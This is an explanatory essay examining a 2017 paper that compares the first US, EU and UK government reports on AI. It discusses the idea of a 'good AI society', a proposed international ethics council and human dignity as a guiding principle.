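# "Artificial Intelligence and the 'Good Society'": a comparison of US, EU and UK AI strategies

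## The paper and the three government reports it compares

In 2016, public bodies in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom published their first general reports on artificial intelligence (AI) and how governments should prepare for it. *Artificial Intelligence and the 'Good Society'*, by Corinne Cath, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt, Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi, compares three of these reports. All five worked at the Oxford Internet Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science. *Science and Engineering Ethics* published the paper online in 2017 and in an issue in 2018.

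They put three questions to each report:

- What picture does it contain of a "good AI society"? This is the authors' name for a society in which AI serves the public good; they leave its content open.
- What roles and responsibilities do its writers give to government, to companies and to researchers?
- Where do its recommendations need improvement?

"Artificial Intelligence and the 'Good Society'" concludes that the reports deal adequately with many separate ethical, social and economic issues, but that none offers a vision, meaning an explicit long-term account of how responsibility, cooperation and values fit together in steering AI. It acknowledges that none of the three may have been intended to provide one. The comparison covers only the first round of reports and excludes the official responses and follow-ups, except that it considers the US report together with two companion documents.

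### Three kinds of document

The US report, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, is an executive branch document from the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the federal government. The Council's subcommittee on AI, with members from twenty departments and agencies, wrote it. The report came out on 12 October 2016, in the last months of the Obama administration, together with a strategic plan for federally funded AI research. The White House released another report, on automation and the economy, in December.

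The EU report, the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2016), is a draft by the Parliament's Committee on Legal Affairs. Mady Delvaux, the rapporteur, was responsible for the text. It is a motion for a resolution with recommendations to the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Commission has the power to propose EU laws, so everything in the draft is a request to it. The full Parliament adopted a modified version on 16 February 2017.

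The UK report, *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016), comes from the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee. This is a select committee, a cross-party group of members of Parliament who scrutinise the work of government. The Government usually has 60 days to reply to a select committee's report. The committee took up the subject after the Government could not produce a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy. It opened its inquiry in March 2016, received 67 written submissions and heard 12 witnesses.

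In their abstract, Cath and colleagues date all three reports to October 2016. This is right for the US and UK reports, but the EU draft is dated 31 May 2016, as they write in their section on it. They also date the UK report to 13 October, one day after its actual date. They suggest that the three bodies might have worked independently of each other, which needs a small qualification because the UK committee knew of the White House workshops and cited the EU draft.

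The difference in status matters more than the dates. The US Council could have written a national strategy, whereas the two parliamentary committees could only ask for one. The UK committee did ask for one, at least for robotics. The same omission is therefore a more serious fault in the US report than in the other two.

### United States: innovation first, under existing rules

According to Cath and colleagues, the unifying theme of the US report is that AI helps innovation and growth, which are good for society. The Council's approach to regulation follows from this. If existing rules cover a risk, policymakers should first ask whether those rules address it adequately, and adapt them if they do not. If a regulatory response would raise compliance costs or slow useful innovation, policymakers should look for ways to reduce that burden without harming safety or fair competition.

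The Council used drones as one of its examples. A federal rule that took effect in August 2016 allowed widespread non-recreational flights of drones under 55 pounds, but only in daytime, at 400 feet or less, within sight of a licensed operator and not over people. The aviation regulator planned to relax these limits as it learned how to do so safely.

The Council's consultation included five public workshops, which the White House science office co-hosted between May and July 2016, and a public call for comments. The workshops drew more than 2,000 people in person, and the call brought 161 responses. Commenters generally thought that broad regulation of AI research or practice would be inadvisable at that time.

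The Council also recommended more federal money for basic and long-term AI research, which private firms tend to underfund. Unclassified federal spending on AI was about $1.1 billion in 2015. The Council wanted agencies to release data for training AI systems, bring technical experts into senior regulatory discussions and study how to make the AI workforce larger and more diverse. It expected automation to hurt lower-wage workers most but left the policy response to the December report.

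Cath and colleagues praise the workshops, the attention to diversity and above all the research plan, which has no counterpart in the EU or UK reports. Their criticisms are more numerous:

- The Council did not ask which values should shape a society that relies on AI. On autonomous weapons, for instance, it went no further than a policy consistent with international humanitarian law.
- It called for unbiased data without settling who has the authority to declare a data set unbiased.
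- It tried to fit AI into rules made for other things, and it did not acknowledge how far its approach depends on free-market assumptions.

The companion documents change this verdict only a little. "Artificial Intelligence and the 'Good Society'" judges that they come closer to a vision than the main report does, but argues that the research plan sets objectives for federally funded research and should not be mistaken for a design for society. The paper endorses the economic report's three policy responses, which are to invest in AI, educate people for future jobs, and support workers through the transition. It also points out that many of the detailed measures would be important even without AI, as the economic report itself admits.

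Some of the paper's evidence is weaker than it looks. The slogan in the heading of its US section, about letting a thousand flowers bloom, is footnoted to an article in the magazine *Wired*, not to the US report. Its complaint about self-regulation uses the example of the Partnership on AI, an industry-led body, but the paper acknowledges that the US report does not explicitly mention such partnerships. The paper also treats the US report's remark that AI can augment human intelligence, if people use it thoughtfully, as a definition of AI. That remark is a hope expressed at the end of the executive summary, and the National Science and Technology Council wrote that practitioners have no single accepted definition. The paper's main criticism still holds, because the Council's own chapter on regulation clearly shows a preference for existing rules.

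### European Union: liability rules for robots

The EU draft starts from a legal problem: someone injured by a robot might be unable to recover damages from anyone. Under the law of the time, the victim could recover damages if the harm was traced to a particular human being, such as the maker, owner or user, who could have foreseen and avoided it. A 1985 directive also made producers liable for defective products without proof of fault, but the victim still had to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them. A robot that learns from experience may cause harm that nobody could have foreseen, and it may have had no defect when it left the factory.

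The Legal Affairs Committee therefore proposed to begin with civil liability and to consider strict liability for whoever is best placed to insure against the harm. It also asked whether robots should have their own legal status. Cath and colleagues note that the committee also proposed compulsory insurance in its draft.

The European Parliament committee also proposed a European agency for robotics and AI, which would give public bodies technical, ethical and regulatory advice and report to Parliament every year. It proposed a register of advanced robots and a charter containing a code of conduct for robotics engineers, a code for research ethics committees, and model licences for designers and users. The charter's principles would include human dignity, equality, privacy and informed consent.

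The committee wanted the Commission to monitor which fields gain and lose jobs. It suggested that companies might have to report how much robotics and AI contribute to their results, for tax and social security purposes. It also invited all member states to consider a general basic income. The paper discusses the tax and reporting ideas but not the basic income, which is arguably the most far-reaching social proposal in the three reports.

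They are right that the draft deals with robots and largely leaves out software without a body. The committee's proposed definition of a smart robot includes a "physical support". But in the preamble, the committee also worried about machines that choose business partners, negotiate terms and conclude contracts, all of which a program could do without a body.

On the role of government, the authors are most positive about the EU report. They welcome its mix of binding law and softer guidance, and think its ethical framework gives governments a clear role in setting a long-term strategy, instead of leaving this to industry and researchers. This praise is somewhat inconsistent with their general verdict that all three reports lack a vision, though a role in setting a strategy is less than a strategy. They criticise the report because its charter would not bind anyone, its ethical principles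 have gaps, and the committee asked for common criteria for testing robots in public places without addressing what kind of rules these should be. They partly excuse the report's narrow focus because the EU has the power to regulate civil liability.

### United Kingdom: no sector-wide rules yet

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee thought it was too soon to regulate the AI sector as a whole, but wanted close ethical, legal and social scrutiny to begin at once. Its main proposal was a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence at the Alan Turing Institute. The commission would establish principles for the development and use of AI, advise the Government on any limits regulation should set, and run a broad public dialogue. Its members would include lawyers, philosophers, social scientists, engineers and computer scientists, as well as representatives of industry, non-governmental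 organisations and the public.

In the evidence, research institutes at Oxford and Cambridge had already suggested a commission modelled on Baroness Warnock's inquiry into IVF in the 1980s, and the innovation foundation Nesta had argued for a "Machine Intelligence Commission".

Digital skills were the other main concern. Witnesses disagreed about how AI would affect employment. Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of the University of Oxford had estimated that 35% of UK jobs were at high risk of automation within 10 to 20 years, but a witness from Deloitte pointed out that this figure was based only on technical feasibility, not costs or political resistance. The committee did not choose between the forecasts, but concluded that people would need to retrain throughout their lives. It criticised the Government for still not having published a Digital Strategy due in January 2016, and was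 equally critical of ministers for not creating the robotics leadership council they had promised in March 2015. It wanted the council set up without delay, followed by a national robotics strategy.

Cath and colleagues call the standing commission an excellent suggestion. They would probably merge it with the Council of Data Ethics that the Government was then setting up, because they see hardware, software and data as one system. All five authors worked at the institute that would have hosted the commission. A footnote at this point begins a disclosure about the institute but breaks off mid-sentence.

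"Artificial Intelligence and the 'Good Society'" argues that the committee left its free-market assumptions unstated and offered no strategic plan, and that training programmes risk being aimless while the role of AI in society remains unclear. It also raises the suspicion that the committee favoured Google DeepMind, since that seems to be the only company it visited. This last point is weak, because the committee visited DeepMind only once, in June 2016, and also heard oral evidence from Microsoft and the robot manufacturer ABB.

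More seriously, the paper sometimes credits the committee with what others told it. The paper praises the committee's call for new regulatory frameworks, but witnesses made that call; the committee itself asked for scrutiny, principles and advice. The paper also presents the view that humanitarian law is the right framework for judging all weapons as the committee's position, but the committee was quoting a Government statement to a United Nations meeting in 2015. Among the committee's recommendations, the paper lists a request that officials explain how humans will keep control of such weapons. That request came from Article 36, a campaign group, and none of the committee's eight conclusions and recommendations mentions weapons.

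Many of the paper's footnotes confusingly cite the UK report on robotics and AI under the entry for another document, the Government's response to an earlier inquiry on big data, but the page numbers fit the robotics and AI report.

The table sets the authors' main findings side by side.

| | US report | EU report | UK report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who leads cooperation | Government with private industry | European Commission and a new agency | Government and a standing commission |
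| Guiding values | Public good, fairness, safety | European and humanistic values, including dignity | Socially beneficial AI, with scrutiny of its ethical and legal effects |
| What the authors praise | Research plan, public consultation | Agency, proposals for legislation | Commission with public debate |
| What they fault | Reliance on old rules and on industry | Narrow focus on robots, non-binding charter | No strategic plan, cautious position on transparency |

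The reports differ sharply on whether AI might one day escape human control, a question the paper does not take up. The US Council thought that concerns about superintelligent machines should have little effect on current policy, because the sensible near-term steps were almost the same whether or not the fears were justified. The EU committee warned that AI might surpass human intellectual capacity within a few decades and, if people did not prepare, threaten their control over their own destiny. The UK committee noted continuing debate about whether general AI was possible, and quoted a warning by Stephen Hawking and others against dismissing it as science fiction.

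### Transparency in the three reports

Transparency here means that people can find out how an AI system reached a decision. It is a good test of the comparison because the authors discuss it for all three reports.

According to Cath and colleagues, the US report treats transparency as an answer to many problems of fairness and accountability, yet recommends no specific methods beyond voluntary industry standards and further research. The report is more cautious and more concrete than they suggest. Several workshop speakers called for transparency where public bodies use AI, but other experts there warned that advanced systems are inherently hard to explain. The Council added that even well-meaning developers can produce biased results.

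It took an example from the computer scientist Moritz Hardt. A model that looks for false names may learn to treat a first name that appears only once in the data as suspicious. It will then wrongly flag people from a small ethnic minority with distinctive names more often than others, even though nobody intended this and the data represent the population correctly. Knowing the developers' intentions would not reveal the problem.

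The National Science and Technology Council described several ways to examine a system: observing it in use, feeding it artificial inputs and observing the results, or publishing some or all of its design. Some federal grants to state and local governments pay for AI systems that make important decisions about individuals. The Council recommended that agencies review the terms of these grants to ensure that the systems give sufficiently transparent results and are supported by evidence of efficacy and fairness. "Artificial Intelligence and the 'Good Society'" does not mention this recommendation. The passage on voluntary standards sets out general US policy on international standards and offers no particular method for explaining AI decisions.

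"Artificial Intelligence and the 'Good Society'" finds transparency in one place in the EU report, the model licence for robot designers. The licence calls for designers to build in tracing tools so that experts, operators and users can each get some account of what a robot did. This duty is substantive, but the charter that contains it would not be binding.

The UK committee used AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, to illustrate the problem. One of its moves was so unusual that commentators assumed a malfunction, and the program could not explain it. This is harmless in a board game, but the committee worried about medicine and finance, and it listed transparency among the issues that need continuous monitoring.

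"Artificial Intelligence and the 'Good Society'", by Cath and colleagues, ranks the UK report above the US one on this point. It credits the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee with the concrete recommendation that the Government take note of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU data protection law that was to apply from 2018. The committee made no such recommendation. It observed that the regulation would create a "right to explanation" of automated decisions, and that nobody yet knew whether or how this would enter UK law after the vote to leave the EU. The praise is also ironic, because the paper's reference list includes a forthcoming article by three of its five authors, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, whose title denies that the regulation contains any such right. Judging by the reports themselves, the US grant condition is the more concrete proposal.

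The paper's conclusion lists transparency, accountability and a positive impact on the economy and society as values common to all three reports. This is in tension with the EU section, where the authors write that the Legal Affairs Committee made neither transparency nor accountability a guiding principle and call this a missed opportunity.

The US and UK reports openly share the values of transparency and accountability, which the EU report at most implies. The draft supports the EU section, since the European Parliament committee's long list of principles contains neither word. The committee does ask for transparency when it discusses liability, but there it means clear and consistent law across the EU. "Artificial Intelligence and the 'Good Society'" suggests that accountability may be implicit in the concern with liability, which is reasonable because liability rules decide who must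 answer for harm. The only basis for inferring transparency is the designer's licence.

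## What a "good AI society" is, and why governments are said to need a vision of one

Cath and colleagues criticise all three reports for lacking a vision of a "good AI society", but they never fully define the term themselves. They say that AI should serve the public good and give only a few hints about what else such a society involves: everyone should share fairly in the benefits and opportunities, AI should be good for cultures and environments as well as individuals, and respect for human dignity should be the foundation.

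A vision of a good AI society has to connect responsibility (who answers for what), cooperation (how government, companies, researchers and civil society work together) and values (what they are working towards).

A vision differs from more familiar kinds of policy, such as a set of ethical principles, which names values but leaves open what they require in practice. *Achieving a 'Good AI Society'*, a 2021 follow-up study by Roberts, Cowls, Taddeo, Floridi and others, gives an example. The EU and the US both support the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, but EU law protects personal data far more strictly than US law. In July 2020 the EU's highest court ruled that the Privacy Shield, a framework for data transfers between the two, gave inadequate protection.

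An industrial strategy deals with investment, data, hardware and skilled people, and can make a country's AI sector grow faster. Cath and colleagues want governments to decide where AI should take society before they ask how quickly. A regulation requires or forbids particular conduct, so a government can write good safety rules for drones without deciding how far its public services should depend on AI or who should gain from it.

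Cath and colleagues call the vision they want a "regulative ideal", the philosopher Immanuel Kant's term for an aim that guides action although nobody can fully attain it. One of Kant's examples was a complete and unified system of knowledge. Scientists will never possess one, but the aim leads them to look for connections between separate findings. Similarly, a government could use the idea of a good AI society to judge whether a policy is a step in the right direction. But they also ask for a "comprehensive socio-political design", which sounds more like a blueprint. A blueprint is much harder to defend than an ideal, and they do not reconcile the two descriptions.

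### Mature information societies

The long-term part of the argument relies on Floridi's idea of a mature information society, whose members take digital technology for granted in every part of life. This maturity depends on what people expect, not on equipment. Finland, Germany and Ireland were at the bottom of a December 2014 ranking by fibre's share of broadband connections, yet Floridi considers all three rather mature.

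A society is mature with respect to some feature when only the feature's absence is informative. Floridi illustrates this with drinking water. A guest in a Paris hotel assumes the tap water is safe, and would learn nothing from a notice confirming it, but would learn something from a notice saying it was unsafe.

Cath and colleagues draw from this the paradox that as a society matures, it relies more on AI and AI has more effect on its shared values, yet people notice AI less because it has become part of the background. Its influence may therefore become harder to see as it grows. By this measure, the reports of 2016 were a sign of immaturity, since AI was still remarkable enough for public bodies to investigate it.

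The paper offers no evidence for the paradox, and the water example suggests a qualification, since people do notice a background technology when it breaks down. The paradox is therefore most convincing for harms that do not look like breakdowns. The US report's model for detecting false names, which wrongly flags people from a small ethnic minority, would seem to most users to be working well. If the paradox holds, a society should decide what it wants from AI while people still notice the technology.

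### The argument for government leadership

The case for a vision has five steps, which Cath and colleagues spread across their introduction and conclusion:

1. AI changes the values that people share, as well as how they live and work.
2. If governments set no direction for AI, companies will set it, sometimes together with academics.
3. Companies and academics do not answer to the public for such choices. Governments have a democratic mandate, and the public can hold them to account.
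4. Steering AI requires an explicit vision.
5. None of the three reports contains one.

"Artificial Intelligence and the 'Good Society'" concludes that governments should lead in developing a vision of a good AI society. It argues that they should not decide everything alone, because social, political, commercial and research interests overlap too much for any single actor to dominate the ethics of AI.

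The claim about values is the least developed. Cath and colleagues warn that people may adapt themselves to inflexible technologies, follow predictions into bubbles of their own making, or find that a system has put them in a generic category they cannot escape. These are changes in how people behave and are treated more than in what they value. Floridi (2018) goes further in *Soft ethics and the governance of the digital*, arguing that the digital revolution transforms people's views about values and their priorities. If this is right, the people who later live with the results of a vision may not share the values it was based on. A vision would therefore need some way of revising those values.

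The claim that someone else will set the direction if governments do not has better support. Corporate research was already driving AI in 2016. Cath and colleagues also see a risk in all three reports that governments will pass responsibility for ethical design to companies and citizens, for instance through ethics training and public education.

Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, find a similar weakness in EU innovation policy. They argue that policymakers tend to treat any innovation as good, and to look for problems that might be solved by technologies established interests are already developing. Policymakers much less often start from a problem and ask which technology would suit it best.

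The argument is strong on accountability but weaker on long-term planning. Cath and colleagues fault private and academic actors for lacking both. Elected governments are publicly accountable, but they do not obviously plan for the long term, and elections can end the plans they do make. The US report came out less than a month before a presidential election, and Cath and colleagues doubted that the Trump administration would carry its recommendations forward.

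### Whether the reports should have contained a vision

Cath and colleagues partly concede that the reports may never have been meant to offer a vision. The National Science and Technology Council said it aimed only to survey the state of AI, its applications and the policy questions it raises, and to recommend specific actions, so it would be unfair to criticise its report for not being a strategy.

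The criticism is fairer if it is aimed at governments rather than the reports. The claim is then that governments had not told the public where they wanted AI to take society, and that their first general reports on AI were a natural place to do so. The paper does not contain enough evidence for this. It examines three first reports, two of them by parliamentary committees that could not set policy, and governments could have set out a vision in other documents.

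### Whether a liberal state may have a vision

Many liberals believe the state should let citizens choose their own idea of a good life without favouring any one idea. A government that sets out to build a "good" AI society seems to break this rule.

Roberts and colleagues respond with ethical pluralism, a position between absolutism and extreme relativism. Absolutists believe that only one vision of a good AI society is valid, whatever a country's history or culture. Extreme relativists believe that nobody can justifiably say anything substantive about the merits of different visions. Ethical pluralists accept many visions as valid, provided that each rests on values seen as desirable both nationally and internationally. Roberts and colleagues expect these values to include democracy, justice, privacy, human rights and environmental protection.

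They compare shared values to electrical plugs. Households around the world use 15 types of plug, but these are similar enough to connect with adapters. In the same way, two societies can share privacy as a value even if they interpret it differently or give it a different priority.

The comparison with plugs explains how countries can have different visions without any of them being arbitrary. But liberals worry about citizens within one country, and the comparison supports their concern, because a country usually settles on one or two standard plugs that everyone has to use.

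The definition of a vision suggests a better reply, because it concerns responsibility, cooperation and shared values, not how individuals should live. A government can decide who is responsible when an AI system makes a harmful decision and still leave people free to pursue their own aims. Liberal constitutions already commit states to rights and democracy in this way. A government also doesn't stay neutral if it leaves such choices to companies.

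It remains unclear who should choose the fundamental values. Armin Grunwald, commenting on a later essay by Floridi about the mature information society, traces Floridi's leading values, such as tolerance and freedom, to the European Enlightenment and its Jewish, Christian and Greek predecessors. This origin is a reason to check whether other societies accept the values in the same sense, though it does not make them wrong. Roberts and colleagues admit that pluralism gives no guidance on how to judge between visions, and they rely on their own ethical views when they compare the EU and the US.

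### Small steps instead of a design

Even if a state may adopt a vision, it might do better without one. Lindblom (1959), in *The Science of "Muddling" Through*, imagined an official who has to make policy on inflation. The official could try to list and rank every relevant value, such as full employment, reasonable profits and the protection of small savings, then compare every possible policy, from abolishing all prices to a completely free market, and calculate which one achieves the most. This would take an enormous amount of information. The official could instead aim to keep prices level, take a few other goals into account and disregard the rest.

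Lindblom called the comprehensive approach the "root" method and the modest one the "branch" method. Officials who use the branch method choose values and policies together, instead of settling their values first, and then repeat the process. Lindblom thought that nobody knew enough about society to avoid repeated mistakes, so a wise policymaker expects each policy to achieve only part of its aim and to have unforeseen effects.

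Bendor (2015), in *Incrementalism*, finds that this critique of comprehensive planning has held up well, but that Lindblom's full alternative has almost disappeared as a coherent strategy. According to Bendor, the main elements of that alternative thrive in many fields, often combined with methods from comprehensive planning.

If a government had to define a good AI society before making policy, it would be using something like the root method. The US aviation regulator's gradual approach to drones was closer to the branch method.

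Genus and Stirling quote a related difficulty, the "dilemma of control" that David Collingridge described in 1980. While a technology is new, people can still control it, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. Once the harms are apparent, control has become slow and costly. According to the *UCLA Law Review* article *Social Control of Technological Risks*, this is because people and institutions have by then adjusted to the technology, and groups with an interest in keeping it obstruct change.

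The dilemma gives some support to Cath and colleagues, who reject treating AI as a utility to regulate only once it is mature. It also counts against a detailed design, because those who design early know the least. Collingridge recommended decisions that are easy to correct, a range of technical options, and systems of many small units rather than a few very large ones. But he did not think correcting errors was enough. Genus and Stirling point out that he saw the choice of which technologies to pursue as one for society, involving competing visions of what technology is for.

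Lindblom conceded that the branch method has no built-in safeguard for all relevant values, and that policymakers who use it may overlook excellent policies simply because earlier steps did not suggest them. He thought dividing the work among agencies would partly remedy this, because each value neglected by one would be a major concern of another. But that requires some agency to be responsible for the neglected value, and if Cath and colleagues are right that people stop noticing AI's influence, nobody may think of creating one.

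Lindblom and Collingridge together make a strong case against a detailed blueprint, but a much weaker one against an ideal that only guides policy. A government could publish a short statement of what it wants AI to do for society, proceed in small steps, and revise both as it learns. Without the statement, it would be hard to tell whether the steps were making progress. Cath and colleagues want a design that can adapt to new challenges, so they would probably accept this approach, though it falls short of the "comprehensive" design they ask for.

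### The visions that strategies already contain

Governments may have visions without calling them that. In *Talking AI into Being*, Bareis and Katzenbach (2021) examined official AI strategies from China, the United States, France and Germany, but did not cover the UK or the 2016 reports. They treat a strategy as a mixture of policy and discourse, in which a government allocates money and sets rules but also presents a picture of the future society, which they call an "imaginary".

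In all four countries they found much the same story. Political leaders describe AI as a revolution that nobody can stop and as a necessity for prosperity and security. They then describe its consequences as uncertain, which creates a need for leadership. The pictures of the future are very different:

- **China:** AI as a means of monitoring society and maintaining social stability.
- **United States:** free enterprise, national leadership and, under Trump, the empowerment of American workers.
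- **France:** AI in the service of humanity, for example in medicine and zero-emission transport.
- **Germany:** AI in manufacturing, together with self-determination and participation for every citizen.

In *The political imaginary of National AI Strategies*, Paltieli likewise argues that democratic governments' strategies help citizens imagine a future AI democracy.

Cath and colleagues accept part of this, because they think each of the three reports has an implicit understanding of AI's role in society. They complain, for instance, that the US documents fit AI into existing national priorities instead of using it as an occasion to reconsider them. But they find that the reports lack an explicit vision. The main reason to want one is that citizens can dispute it and hold a government to it.

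Bareis and Katzenbach's findings strengthen this reply. When leaders describe AI as inevitable, they leave little room to discuss whether society should use it at all, or for what. The two researchers warn that such stories narrow political imagination by encouraging people to expect technical solutions to structural problems. In *I miss imaginaries that spell out ideas of AI as a public good* (2019), an interview from the Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society, Katzenbach complains about the lack of shared visions of how AI could serve the public.

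Their study also shows that an explicit vision can do harm. Once a government has promised a particular future and spent heavily on it, it struggles to change course, which is the opposite of what Collingridge recommended. An explicit vision can also be a bad one. The Chinese government states openly that it wants to use AI to detect changes in the psychology of groups early, so that it can keep society stable. This vision of AI's place in society is clear, but few people who share the values on the pluralists' list would call it a good AI society.

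### Two gaps in the paper's own account

The value of a vision therefore depends on its content, which Cath and colleagues decline to provide. They ask what the "human project" should be for the mature information societies of this century, and call this the most difficult question behind the whole debate, but say that a comparative analysis is not the place to answer it. This is reasonable, because they want the answer to come from a wide public process. But it makes the paper much more useful for checking whether a government has a vision than for judging whether that vision is good.

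They also leave out general AI, meaning AI at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. The National Science and Technology Council discussed it in 2016 and thought machines were very unlikely to match or exceed broad human intelligence within 20 years, because decades of attempts to extend specialised systems had made little progress. It also noted that expert estimates of when this would happen ranged from 2030 to centuries away.

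Such forecasts gave the authors some reason to focus on other matters. But they were writing about the societies in which future generations will live, and most of the range of estimates falls within those generations' lifetimes. Half of the Council's 20 years have now passed. The omission also affects the argument for government leadership, which assumes that people will direct AI and is only about which people should. That assumption might not hold for general AI.

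## The proposed remedy: human dignity and an international council

Cath and colleagues end by proposing an international council that would work out what a good AI society is, guided by the principle of human dignity. They describe both the council and the principle only briefly and leave most of the practical details open.

### A council that governments set up and then leave alone

Cath and colleagues want governments, companies, civil society and researchers to join an international process of research and consultation that would establish an independent Council on AI and Data Ethics. All these groups would contribute to the council as equals. It would advise governments, companies and other organisations on long-term strategies for AI, but would have no power to make rules.

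The council's first task would be foresight, which means describing the future that society would like AI to help bring about before giving much ethical advice. This would supply the vision that the paper found missing from the three reports.

The proposed council had a gap to fill. In 2016 the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee listed several separate efforts, including an ethics board at Google DeepMind, an initiative by a professional body for engineers and the European Parliament's work on robots. The committee could not tell whether any of the groups involved were learning from the others.

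Under the proposal, governments would organise the process and the council would then run itself independently. This is coherent, but hard to reconcile with the paper's argument that governments should lead because they are accountable to the public. The public could not hold an independent council to account, and companies and academics would have the same standing on it as governments. The simplest solution would be for the council to propose a vision and for elected parliaments to decide whether to adopt it.

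Cath and colleagues do not explain who would appoint the members, who would pay for the council or how it would settle disagreements. If governments chose the members, they could choose people unlikely to criticise them. If each group chose its own members, somebody would still have to decide which organisations represent civil society.

"Artificial Intelligence and the 'Good Society'" also gives governments no particular reason to listen to its proposed council. It says the UK committee's proposed commission will work only if government, industry and researchers rely on its advice. The same is true of the paper's own council. Nesta, the innovation foundation, wanted its proposed Machine Intelligence Commission to have powers like those of the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, which no longer existed by 2016. Even an established advisory body may not last.

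### The example of internet standards

Cath and colleagues call their plan ambitious but far from impossible, because bodies that set internet standards already work in a similar way, from the bottom up and with many kinds of participants. They do not name such a body, but a leading example is the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which developed the protocol that web browsers use to fetch pages. Corinne Cath, the paper's first author, later spent years studying the IETF, and her findings weaken the comparison.

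Cath's *The Technology We Choose to Create* draws on 65 interviews and two years of fieldwork to describe what happened when human rights advocates joined the organisation. In October 2014 two advocates proposed to study how internet standards affect human rights. They formed a research group with about 75 active participants, roughly a third each from industry, campaign groups and universities. In October 2017 the group published guidelines for engineers, which Cath co-authored as rapporteur.

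The advocates then had little success getting engineers to use the guidelines. The IETF's mission statement says neither the internet nor the organisation is value-neutral. But most engineers saw their protocols as voluntary tools and thought it was not their place to dictate how anyone used them, so they resisted the human rights work as too prescriptive. Cath also found that a social concern had little chance of influencing a design unless engineers could measure it.

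Formal openness did not make participation in the IETF equal. The organisation often works through public mailing lists, and participants hum to show support for a proposal instead of voting. An essay on Hackcurio, a website about hacker culture, reports that the IETF also has a reputation for running on "loud men talking loudly". Cath (2021) argued in slides for a meeting of network operators that people confuse open procedures with a culture accessible to everyone. *Send Conservatively, Accept Liberally* (Cath, 2026) likewise finds that the IETF's cultural practices undermine its stated commitment to openness.

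Most of this research came after the paper, which can't fairly be expected to reflect it. But Cath had already written a master's thesis on the human rights group in 2015. After she presented it to network operators in 2016, one remarked that a "young female anthropologist pushes all the wrong buttons".

A council could copy the open procedures of the IETF without gaining the influence of its standards. Engineers can test whether a protocol works, and companies have a strong reason to adopt a common one because their networks must connect. Governments have no comparable technical reason to adopt a council's description of a good society, and nobody can test that description in the same way.

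### What dignity would forbid

Human dignity is the worth that every person has simply by being human. Cath and colleagues connect it to three legal texts:

- The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 refers to dignity in its preamble and in Article 1, under which all people are born free and equal in dignity and rights.
- The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights protects dignity in its first article.
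- The General Data Protection Regulation assumes it implicitly, according to the authors.

"Artificial Intelligence and the 'Good Society'" expresses the hope that dignity will encourage respect for people as individuals and groups, and for their cultures and environments. The paper does not apply dignity to a case, but its warning about inescapable categories suggests one.

Suppose a welfare office uses a program to score claimants by how closely they resemble people who were overpaid in the past, and stops payments to everyone with a high score. One claimant has moved three times in a year and has irregular earnings. Her payments stop because many people with this pattern were overpaid.

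Suppose also that the office collected its data lawfully, keeps them secure and uses no more than it needs. She then has little to complain about under a narrow right to privacy. If the program is equally accurate for men and women and for every ethnic group, and puts none of them at a disadvantage, a rule against discrimination does not help her either.

In *AI and the Crisis of the Self*, Ulgen argues that human dignity requires recognising people as agents who can reason, judge and choose, and treating them in ways that do not diminish this capacity. Ulgen objects to algorithms that set students' grades because they reduce individuals to statistics without any human judgement. A welfare office does the same to a claimant when nothing she could say about her circumstances makes any difference.

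On this view, the office may not stop her payments because of the score alone. It must give her a chance to explain herself to someone who can change the decision. This would be true even if the score were right about most people or the office treated all claimants equally badly. The office could probably still use scores to decide which files a caseworker reads first without violating claimants' dignity.

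### Is the concept empty?

Cath and colleagues acknowledge that many people consider dignity an empty concept and that people understand it differently. The best-known statement of the objection is *Dignity is a useless concept*, a 2003 editorial in the *British Medical Journal* by the bioethicist Ruth Macklin. Macklin argued that in medical ethics dignity means no more than respect for persons or for their autonomy, so the word could be dropped without loss.

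The welfare case partly supports Macklin. The claimant complains that the office ignored her as someone who can give reasons, which is a complaint about respect for persons. Ulgen's definition also relies heavily on autonomy. More specific rules may be enough in practice. EU data protection law already restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing. Ulgen reports that when the International Baccalaureate used an algorithm to grade students who could not sit exams during the Covid-19 pandemic, Norway's data protection authority objected that the organisation had not processed grades fairly, accurately and transparently. The authority did not need a separate rule about dignity to make this objection.

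But dignity covers some cases that autonomy does not. A claimant with severe dementia may be unable to understand or contest the decision, yet officials would still be wrong to humiliate him or leave him without food. Macklin could reply that respect for persons covers him too. In that case the disagreement is mostly about words, and "respect for persons" needs as much interpretation as "dignity".

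Floridi gives dignity a different role in *On Human Dignity as a Foundation for the Right to Privacy* (2016), arguing that privacy should rest directly on dignity, not on other rights such as property. If so, dignity justifies privacy rules and helps courts interpret them when a new technology raises questions lawmakers did not foresee. This role is useful but much smaller than guiding the design of a whole society. Dignity can rule out the welfare office's procedure, but it does not determine how much a country should spend on welfare or how far public services should depend on AI.

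It is also doubtful whether the principle can guide all three governments. Two of the three legal texts, the data protection regulation and the Charter, are European. The UK kept a version of the regulation when it left the EU, but not the Charter. The United States voted for the Universal Declaration, but the declaration is not a binding treaty and the US Constitution does not mention dignity. Dignity is also not among the guiding values that Cath and colleagues find in the US report.

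Ulgen maintains that dignity is a universal value and finds versions of it in Hinduism, Confucianism, Islam and the African tradition of ubuntu. These examples show that the idea is not only European, but they differ on who has dignity. By Ulgen's account, some Hindu conceptions depend on class, the Islamic one is a status God gives to the pious, and the ancient Romans used *dignitas* to set people of high rank apart. The Universal Declaration, by contrast, recognizes dignity in everyone equally. An international council could not assume that its members already shared that version, so it would have to argue for it.

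### From one principle to five

Floridi soon helped to give the good AI society more content. He chaired a committee of 12 experts for AI4People, an initiative that began in February 2018. Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018), in *AI4People*, compared six existing sets of principles, which contained 47 principles between them. They found that most of these fitted the four principles commonly used in medical ethics, and added a fifth:

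- **Beneficence:** AI should do good.
- **Non-maleficence:** it should not do harm.
- **Autonomy:** people should keep the power to decide.
- **Justice:** its benefits should be fairly shared.
- **Explicability:** people should be able to understand how a system works and know who is accountable for it.

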